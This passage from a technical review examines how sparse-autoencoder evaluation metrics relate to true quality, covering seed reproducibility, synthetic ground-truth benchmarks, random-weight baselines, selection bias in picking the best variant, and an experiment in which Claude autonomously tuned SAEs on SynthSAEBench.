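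The overlap in latents between seeds rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents. It was lower for TopK than for ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. ReLU SAEs ranked last on most of SAEBench's metrics, so one design can score better than another on the benchmark even though its latents are harder to reproduce.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the share Paulo and Belrose found, but the language model is different and a match here requires only similar decoder directions.

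The unstable latents, which rarely reappear, also matter less to the SAE's output. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often respond to surface details such as a fragment of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. Switching off the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable ones.

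This largely explains why two SAEs can have similar scores but different latents. Loss recovered depends mostly on the frequent, stable latents. Sparse probing needs only one suitable latent for each concept, whatever its position or exact direction. Autointerp averages over a random sample of latents, so different sets of equally describable latents get the same score. None of these metrics checks whether a particular latent would reappear in another training run.

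Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents lie mostly within a limited part of the activation space, and that this part is much the same for every seed, so the latents are not simply random. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to divide it up differently. In three dimensions, for example, two sets of three perpendicular directions can span the same space even though no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would match under the usual 0.7 rule.

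In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its partner from another seed's SAE, using SAEs for two image models. SAEs from different seeds scored almost identically on the usual measures. In one setting, the unexplained variance was between 0.104 and 0.105 for all five seeds, and the number of active latents was between 552 and 554.

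Li removed each latent from the model's activations, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the latent's partner. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the passes were not accidental.

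Similar directions did not guarantee that two latents were interchangeable. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7. Two latents can add the same direction but fire on different parts of an image. Counts of shared latents may therefore overstate how many are interchangeable.

Li also tested whether a combination of latents in the second SAE could succeed where a single partner failed. A weighted sum of all its latents raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 of 2,560 in the hardest setting. This seems to conflict with the idea that the SAEs merely divide up the same space differently. The two findings are compatible if the directions cover the same space but the latents fire on different inputs, since fixed weights can't change when a latent fires. The findings also come from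 different kinds of model, so the explanation remains open.

Bolik and colleagues use "instability" to describe an effect within a single SAE, where adding a compatible adjective to a noun switches off some of the latents that the noun had activated. Their result does not involve retraining, so it does not measure seed noise.

Several methods aim to make latents more reproducible, but a method can look better than it is when the SAEs being compared share starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, and attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, to shared initial weights. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn that matches between Gemma Scope SAEs may partly reflect a shared seed, because the developers told them that they had started every SAE from the same one.

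To get more reproducible latents, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE of the original size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular latent can therefore seek reproducibility without losing much on the benchmark. But they need to test for it separately, by retraining from different starting weights and checking that the latent reappears and has the same effect.

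## Whether the scores track quality when the right answer is known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a program that makes artificial activation vectors from features they chose, so researchers can calculate the true quality of any SAE trained on those vectors. Chanin used it in the audit to compare SAEBench-style scores with the SAEs' true quality.

### Activations built from known features

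SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap. The program draws them at random and then pushes them apart a little, but a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is still about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

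The program makes each activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to fire on 2.5% of vectors would have a threshold of 1.96, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 that often. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, with four children under each parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent fires, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
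3. It gives each active feature a random strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a constant vector.

The features' target rates of occurrence range from 40% of vectors down to a small fraction of 1%. On average, 34 features are active at once. The hierarchy creates the conditions for absorption, and the correlations make an SAE more likely to mix features that occur together.

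The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than their language models have features. Chanin assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. These are the "common" features below, and the other 12,288 are "rare". The SAE trains only on the finished vectors, without access to the list of features.

### GT-MCC and GT-F1

GT-MCC measures how closely the latents' decoder directions match the true feature directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages:

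$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. All directions have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity.

One-to-one pairing prevents two latents from being matched to the same feature. Suppose one latent has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 with two features, and another has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. Both are closest to the first feature, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing gives a mean similarity of (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.

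GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It matches each latent to its closest feature and calculates precision $P$, the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall $R$, the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires. The latent's F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, and GT-F1 is the average F1 over all latents.

The two measures favour different L0 values because only GT-F1 penalises a latent for firing too often. Suppose a feature is present in 100 vectors. If its latent fires on 80 of those and 20 others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If a lower threshold makes the latent fire on 90 of them and 90 others, recall rises to 0.9, but precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.64. The decoder direction could stay the same, which would leave GT-MCC unchanged.

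As L0 rose in the trained SAEs, recall improved and precision fell. GT-F1 fell in most designs, while GT-MCC rose slightly or levelled off. The two measures can therefore rank SAEs differently, and Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either one.

The best SAE reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on labelled activation vectors averaged 0.974 on the common features. The vectors therefore contain enough information to detect the features more accurately than any of the SAEs did.

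### The test on 35 SAEs

For the audit, Chanin trained SAEs of five designs at seven L0 values each and created synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. The sparse probing version has 92 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. Some tasks combine two or three features, since a human concept like "the letter L" may correspond to several features, such as capital L and lowercase l. The TPP version uses 60 groups of four sibling features in place of professions. The SCR version uses 9 to 12 pairs of concepts made from common features in different trees. In each pair, one concept is the target and the other is unwanted.

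The table gives the rank correlation between each score and each measure of the truth, averaged over three random sets of tasks. A value of +1 means the score ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse. With 35 SAEs, a score unrelated to quality would have a correlation outside ±0.33 about one time in 20.

| Score | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
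| Sparse probing, one common feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, several common features, k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, several common features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, common and rare features, k = 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature, k = 16 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP, common features, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, common features, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
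| TPP, rare features, N = 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks quality best. Its scores correlate with GT-MCC on every task that involves a common feature, at every k tested. Rare features serve as a check, because an SAE with no latent for a feature shouldn't score well on it. The correlation is weak for these features, as expected.

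Sparse probing also saturates. Probes using 16 latents detected single common features with more than 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score can't separate a good SAE from a mediocre one on those tasks. Saturation may matter less on language models, where the published scores with one to five latents are mostly between 0.7 and 0.9.

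TPP with 10 latents has no correlation with GT-MCC and a strong negative correlation with GT-F1. Sparsity may explain part of this, because TPP rises with L0 on language models, while GT-F1 mostly falls with L0 on the synthetic data. The two would therefore move in opposite directions even if TPP measured only sparsity. TPP also correlates better with GT-MCC on rare features than on common ones, whereas a valid metric should show the opposite pattern.

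How well SCR ranks SAEs depends on how many latents are switched off. With 10, it ranks them fairly well, but with 500, it tends to rank better SAEs lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true features as its decoder directions and an encoder that returns their exact strengths. Even with 10 latents switched off, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One plausible explanation is that 10 latents are too many to remove from a perfect SAE. Each unwanted concept in the test consists of one or two features, so the perfect SAE needs at most two latents to represent it. The other eight or more represent something else, and removing them could harm the classifier. This could also explain the reversal at N = 500. A good SAE concentrates the target concept in a few latents, so removal can eliminate all of it, while a poor SAE spreads the concept over many latents, some of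 which remain.

### Whether reconstruction tracks the truth

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested reconstruction with simpler synthetic data. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features, and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

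When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The features in this test overlap severely. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, so the low recovery rates may exaggerate the problem for real models. The test still shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering the features.

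Reconstruction can still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also trained eight SAEs on SynthSAEBench, two of each design. Explained variance ranged from 0.773 to 0.947, and the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.309 to 0.825. The two measures rank the eight SAEs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But in tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1 scores, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

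### How the evaluator's settings change the verdict

The correlation between SCR and GT-MCC is positive for N up to 20, but falls to −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 for their main results, where the correlation is still positive. In 2025 they also found that the differences between designs on SCR and TPP were consistent for N between 5 and 50 and broke down only at 500. They consider 500 latents too many for a person to examine.

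This consistency supports the metrics, but it doesn't show that they rank designs correctly, because a metric could give the same wrong ranking at every N. In the synthetic test, SCR already has the wrong sign at N = 50.

It is also unclear how values of N carry over from synthetic SAEs to real ones. Fifty latents are 1.2% of a 4,096-latent dictionary. The same share would be about 200 latents in an SAE with 16,000 and 800 in one with 65,000. If the share matters more than the number, SCR at N = 20 is even safer on large SAEs than the synthetic results suggest. If the number matters more, the sign changes not far above the standard setting.

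SCR's correlation with GT-MCC also depends on how the evaluator trains the probes. Chanin varied the probe's training batch size for one random set of tasks, using all the SAEs, including the perfect one and three deliberately damaged ones. At N = 10, the correlation was highest, at +0.79, with SAEBench's default batch size of 16. It was +0.72 with 8, +0.70 with 32 and +0.54 with 64.

The choice of tasks seems to matter about as much. With the default batch size and the same SAEs, the correlation averages +0.64 over the three sets of tasks. It is +0.79 on the first set, so the other two must average about +0.57.

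Chanin also varied the synthetic model, repeating the test on three modified versions of SynthSAEBench with five new SAEs trained on each. The table shows the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and GT-MCC among the trained SAEs.

| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | +0.65 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | +0.30 |
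| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 |

The swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is weak evidence against SCR because each correlation comes from only five SAEs. If the true correlation were +0.65 on every synthetic model, samples of five could easily produce values from about −0.5 to nearly +1. Chanin considers the swing too large to result from the choice of tasks and treats it as evidence that SCR is unreliable, but the reversal at large N is much stronger evidence because it comes from many more SAEs.

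TPP also tracks GT-MCC better on the modified models. On common features with N = 10, the correlation between the two is +0.18 on the original model and between +0.65 and +0.77 on the other three. These figures include the perfect SAE and the three damaged ones, which are easy to rank correctly, so they probably overstate how well TPP separates ordinary SAEs. Even so, TPP's failure may partly depend on how the original model generates its features.

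Sparse probing's correlation with GT-MCC on single rare features also changes, rising from +0.23 on the original model to +0.73 when features fire more often, again with the damaged and perfect SAEs included. Chanin suggests that common latents that fire along with a rare feature then help the probe recognise it. A high probing score therefore doesn't always mean that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

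These results all come from artificial data, and real activations may differ. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction, but some concepts in language models may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They see the benchmark as a minimum standard for SAE designs, because a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

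That argument is weaker for metrics, because the tasks are artificial too. A professor's biography differs from a nurse's in many features, whereas the synthetic tasks involve only a few. TPP and SCR could work better on real professions than on synthetic siblings, but these tests don't show that they do. Similarly, sparse probing's good result supports using it on language models but doesn't prove that it ranks SAEs correctly there.

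### Scores that fall during training

Training should generally improve an SAE, so a score that keeps falling during training is suspicious. Chanin looked for such scores in four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. He fitted a straight line to each score over the course of training, excluding the first 100 million tokens.

With 10 latents switched off, TPP rose during training for all four SAEs, by 0.010 to 0.039 per billion tokens, but with 50 or more it fell for all four. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every number of latents tested. With 10 latents switched off, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the SAE with k at 50 and by 0.033 for the one with k at 100. Over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, the faster decline comes to about 0.09, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference in SCR on the larger Gemma Scope SAE.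 For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR clearly declined only with 50 or more latents switched off.

Chanin concludes that the metrics are at fault, but the decline in SCR at small N could be a correct measurement of a real problem. Longer training also worsened the absorption scores of the large BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained, so these SAEs may really become worse at keeping a concept in a few latents. The Matryoshka design resists absorption, and the Matryoshka SAE with k at 50 showed a slight rise in SCR at N = 10. The negative correlations on synthetic data are harder to explain this way, because the features there are known.

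### SAEs damaged on purpose

The synthetic test can't include autointerp, which needs text that a judge model can read, or RAVEL, which needs a language model whose answers can change. To check whether these metrics still detect obvious damage, Chanin made two broken copies of the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents.

The first copy has a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires exactly when it did before but adds some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The second has random weights in place of the trained ones, and a single threshold for all latents gives it almost the same L0 as the original (124.5 against 124.7). The table shows average scores over three runs. Several metrics used fewer tasks or latents than usual, so these scores are comparable only with each other.

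| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder makes the SAE useless for reconstructing activations or editing the model, but it doesn't change the two probing scores or the autointerp score, because they don't depend on the decoder.

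RAVEL and SCR fall sharply for both broken copies. TPP also falls almost to zero, but the original SAE's score was already low and had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, so the drop of 0.042 is not clearly larger than the noise. SCR detects a fault that the more reliable sae-probes metric misses entirely, but reconstruction error would also detect it and is much less noisy than SCR.

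The SAE with random weights still gets 0.744 on sparse probing. If guessing is right half the time, its improvement over guessing is about two thirds of the original SAE's. With more than 16,000 random latents to choose from, some will happen to respond more to one class of text than to another, so a probing score of 0.75 is little evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

The random copy's autointerp score of 0.694 is slightly below the roughly 0.71 that a judge would usually get by always answering "no". The original SAE scores only about 0.1 higher than the random copy, which leaves little room to distinguish between good SAEs.

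### SAEs trained with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score if training can't change one of its main parts. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same data in the same order, mainly for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
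- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper's abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's disentangle score). The full results are less striking. The next table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

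| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The probing figure in the abstract comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on RAVEL, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing, especially with five latents. Korznikov and colleagues also tried two kinds of random starting weights for each baseline and used whichever worked better, which favours the baselines slightly.

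They repeated the comparison with JumpReLU, another layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B, making 30 comparisons per metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equally good, because three seeds may have been too few to detect a difference.

RAVEL is also uninformative in two of the three settings. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, so the scores are close together because even the trained SAEs barely succeed at editing.

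The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because an SAE's directions stayed near their starting points early in training, even after reconstruction had mostly stopped improving. They calculate that a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature, and conclude that SAEs with this decoder can't have learned meaningful directions.

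But the limit still lets training turn each latent a long way toward a real feature. A latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This freedom may explain why the soft-frozen SAE does as well as the trained one on RAVEL.

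Raising the required similarity to 0.95 reduced the scores only slightly. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, one-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637, and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. Even with this limit, a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature.

The fully frozen versions are cleaner tests. The frozen encoder scores 0.638 on one-latent probing. Its improvement over guessing is about 60% of the trained SAE's, close to what Chanin found with random weights and five latents. Two separate experiments suggest that more than half of an SAE's apparent success at probing may come from having very many latents to choose from.

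The fully frozen and soft-frozen versions should also be considered separately for autointerp. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, and the trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. These results come from one run with 200 latents per SAE. Half of the test passages activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5, and the scores aren't comparable with SAEBench's.

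Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric. A probing score of 0.75 is stronger evidence for a design if a random encoder of the same size scores 0.64 than if it scores 0.74.

### SAEs for an untrained language model

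Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and another set on a copy of the model with its random starting weights. The untrained model has learned no concepts, so SAEs trained on it should score much lower.

The sparse probing and SCR scores tracked quality. On both, the SAEs for the untrained model did about as well as single entries of the raw activation vector, or worse. But on autointerp, the SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the untrained one. An untrained model's activations still depend on the words in its input, so a latent can respond to one word and be easy to describe. A high autointerp score is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents something the model has learned.

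On TPP, the SAEs for the untrained model scored higher than those for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the metric is bad. TPP measures changes in a probe's accuracy within one language model, and probes start from a lower accuracy on the untrained model. In the sparse-probing tasks, for example, probes on the full activation vector were 84% accurate on the untrained model and 94% accurate on the trained one.

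Their objection to comparing TPP across models is reasonable, but the lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the result by itself. A probe that starts at 84% has less room to fall than one that starts at 94%, which should lower its TPP score. The weaker probes may be easier to disrupt because they depend on fewer latents, such as those for a few telltale words. A high TPP score would then partly reflect how fragile the probes are. The same problem could affect comparisons within one language model if a design gets its score from latents for telltale words instead of a latent for the profession.

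## Picking the best of many variants, by hand or with AI agents

Researchers usually train many variants and report the one that scores best, and AI agents now let them try far more. The winning score is then too high on average, even on a valid metric.

### How luck inflates the top score

When Chanin repeatedly scored the larger Gemma Scope SAE on SCR with 10 latents, the standard deviation was 0.008. Suppose a researcher scores 20 equally good SAEs once each, with that much noise, and picks the highest. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner seems better than the average SAE by 1.87 × 0.008 = 0.015. With 100 SAEs, the multiplier is 2.51 and the apparent gain is 0.020.

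Training-seed noise adds to this, because each SAE comes from its own training run. If it had a standard deviation of 0.016 (an invented figure), the total would be √(0.008² + 0.016²), or about 0.018, and the apparent gains would more than double:

| SAEs tried | Multiplier | Gain from rescoring noise alone | Gain with training-seed noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
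| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The multiplier grows quickly over the first few variants and then slowly, so even a small search by hand matters. Levinson tried nine penalty settings, and for nine equally good settings the multiplier is already about 1.5. The count should include every variant the researcher trained and discarded, though readers usually can't see those.

The usual thresholds for noise don't account for this selection. If the standard deviation is exactly 0.008, a single new SAE would beat an equally good baseline by more than 0.022 about one time in 40. The best of 20 new SAEs would do so about one time in five.

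When the variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large that part is. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better, but the calculation applies to any such choice. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and $e$ is that of the noise, then on average

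$$\text{real share of the lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If the variants' true quality and the noise in their scores both have a standard deviation of 0.008, the top scorer of 20 leads the average variant by about 0.021, and half of that lead reflects better quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.002, as it might for small adjustments to one setting, the expected lead is still 0.015, but only 0.001 of it reflects better quality. Choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random, but its score is a poor guide to how much better.

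Comparing every variant with a single baseline score is also risky, because a baseline that happened to score low makes all the variants look like improvements. A researcher can reduce this risk with little extra effort by training and scoring the baseline several times.

Scoring the winning SAE again removes luck in the benchmark scores, but not luck in training. Someone who only wants to use that SAE still benefits from a lucky training run, but showing that its design is better requires new training runs of that design.

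### Quirks that more seeds can't fix

A long search can also find variants that suit the particular tasks in a benchmark. For example, a variant that happens to separate gender and sentiment well would score higher on SCR with every seed, even if it handled all other concepts worse. Researchers can detect this only by testing the variant on tasks, data or models they didn't use to choose it.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine learning research, separates the same two problems. The first is that worse solutions can survive because of favourable random seeds. The second is that using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner leads to overfitting, which gets worse as the search gets longer.

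Hu and Tang measured how much a loop can inflate its score by reusing the same test questions. They let Qwen language models propose four rewrites at a time, then compared the final score on the reused questions with accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 reused questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This is a reason to prefer metrics with many tasks, such as sae-probes, although its 113 datasets can have quirks too.

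Their remedy is to score both the starting version and the final one on fresh questions. With 64 fresh questions, the reported gain was correct on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably lead to better final versions, so fresh questions mainly help to report a gain honestly.

### Claude's run on SynthSAEBench

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), Chanin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent to tune SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with known features. The best earlier design, a Matryoshka SAE, had a GT-F1 of 0.88 and a GT-MCC of 0.78.

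A program repeatedly gave Claude the same prompt, which told it to follow the instructions in a task file. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report that it could read in later rounds. Chanin steered it by editing the list of ideas in the file. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes, so a single GPU could train up to 72 a day.

GT-F1 reached 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97, about the same as the supervised probes that he had treated as a ceiling. GT-MCC rose to 0.84. The final SAE combined five changes:

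| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with a high $k$ and lower it steadily to the target | an option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the middle Matryoshka levels from influencing the smaller ones | an option in Chanin's code, which he also hinted at |
| Refine the encoder's first answer, based on the LISTA algorithm | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed activation vectors (TERM loss) | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
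| Sort latents by how often they fire before applying the Matryoshka loss | Chanin |

*Sparse but Wrong* gives some independent support for lowering $k$ during training. It found that starting with too many active latents did less lasting harm than starting with too few. The SAEs in Llama Scope, another public collection, had also been trained with a decreasing $k$.

The second change affects which reconstructions train which latents. With levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, the first 128 latents are no longer trained on the reconstructions from 512 and 2,048, but they are still trained on the full one. Claude's version is a compromise between the ordinary Matryoshka loss and the one Bussmann and colleagues had tried, in which larger reconstructions didn't train the earlier latents at all.

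Sorting deals with latents that end up in the wrong level. If a late latent learns a common concept, the ordinary design pushes it to unlearn that concept so that an earlier latent can learn it. Sorting instead moves the latent to an earlier level. It also moves dead latents to the last level, which Chanin says helps revive them. He describes the gain from the TERM loss as very minor.

The change that impressed him most was the encoder. The 2010 method, LISTA, trains a neural network to imitate a slower algorithm that finds a sparse sum step by step. An ordinary SAE encoder takes only one such step. Claude's version calculates a first answer, checks what the reconstruction got wrong, and corrects the pre-activations before choosing the active latents again:

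$$z_0 = W_E(x - b_D) + b_E, \qquad h_0 = \text{BatchTopK}(z_0)$$

$$z_1 = z_0 + \eta \, W_E\,(x - b_D - W_D h_0), \qquad h_1 = \text{BatchTopK}(z_1)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, and 0.3 worked best.

An invented example shows why this can help. Two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, there are no biases, and latents fire above a threshold of 2.5. The activation vector is (5, 0), so only the first concept is present. Because the directions overlap, the pre-activations are 5 and 3, and both latents fire. The reconstruction is (6.8, 2.4), so the error is (−1.8, −2.4). Passing that error through the encoder gives −1.8 and −3. Adding 0.3 times these values lowers the pre-activations to 4.46 and 2.1, so the second latent correctly stops firing.

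With more than three rounds of correction, or with extra learned weights, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same in Matching Pursuit SAEs, and warned that more expressive encoders can easily overfit. The true features of a language model are unknown, so a researcher who judged by reconstruction there would have kept adding rounds.

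### What the synthetic gains show

Luck alone probably can't explain a rise of 0.09 in GT-F1. For the best of 100 equally good SAEs to gain that much, scores from identical settings would need a standard deviation of about 0.036. Overfitting to the benchmark is the larger concern, because Claude tuned every change on one synthetic model with one fixed set of features. Chanin suspects that overfitting accounts for part of the success, and planned to repeat the test on synthetic models with other properties.

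The rise in GT-MCC is also substantial. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the features' true strengths, in effect giving it a perfect encoder, and it reached only about 0.87. Claude's changes closed two thirds of the gap to that score. The decoder probably fell short of 1 because it shifts its directions to compensate for the 12,288 features that have no latent.

Bart Bussmann, who co-created the Matryoshka design, replied that he had run the same experiment two weeks earlier with a group of Claude agents. They reached a GT-F1 of 0.989 by a different method, called leave-one-out refinement. It needs no change to training. After the SAE has chosen its active latents, the method gives each one a score:

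$$s_i = d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + h_i \|d_i\|^2$$

This score measures how much of latent $i$'s direction would be missing from the reconstruction if that latent were switched off. The method switches off any latent whose score is at or below a threshold. In the example above, the first latent scores −1.8 + 5 = 3.2 and the second scores −3 + 3 = 0. A threshold of 0 removes only the second, and the reconstruction becomes exact.

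The method removes about a third of the active latents, so it also lowers L0. GT-F1 tends to fall as L0 rises on this benchmark, so a fair test would compare the refined SAE with an ordinary one trained at the lower L0. The refinement leaves the decoder unchanged, so it can't improve GT-MCC.

A score of 0.989 is higher than the probes' average of 0.974, but it doesn't show that the SAE detects each feature better than a probe does. GT-F1 can score several latents against the same easy feature, whereas the probes' average covers all the common features.

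Both runs found ways to correct the encoder's first output using the reconstruction error. This suggests that the one-step encoder is a weakness, at least on this data. Two independent discoveries would be stronger evidence, but both runs used Claude models and the same benchmark.

### The attempt to confirm the gains on language models

Chanin then tried Claude's changes on SAEs for language models and scored them with SAEBench. The results were mixed, with TPP rising while SCR fell. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with $\eta$ at 0.3, the value that had worked best on synthetic data. With smaller values, he couldn't tell its effect from noise. He thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but he hadn't trained enough SAEs to prove it.

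Cost was the main obstacle. Chanin estimated that testing one change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute. In a day, one GPU can train so many SAEs on synthetic data that testing them all this way would cost over $70,000. An agent can therefore iterate quickly on synthetic data, but checking most of its ideas on real language models would be too expensive. Bussmann's method should be cheaper to check because it works on existing SAEs, but he had not run SAEBench on it when he described it.

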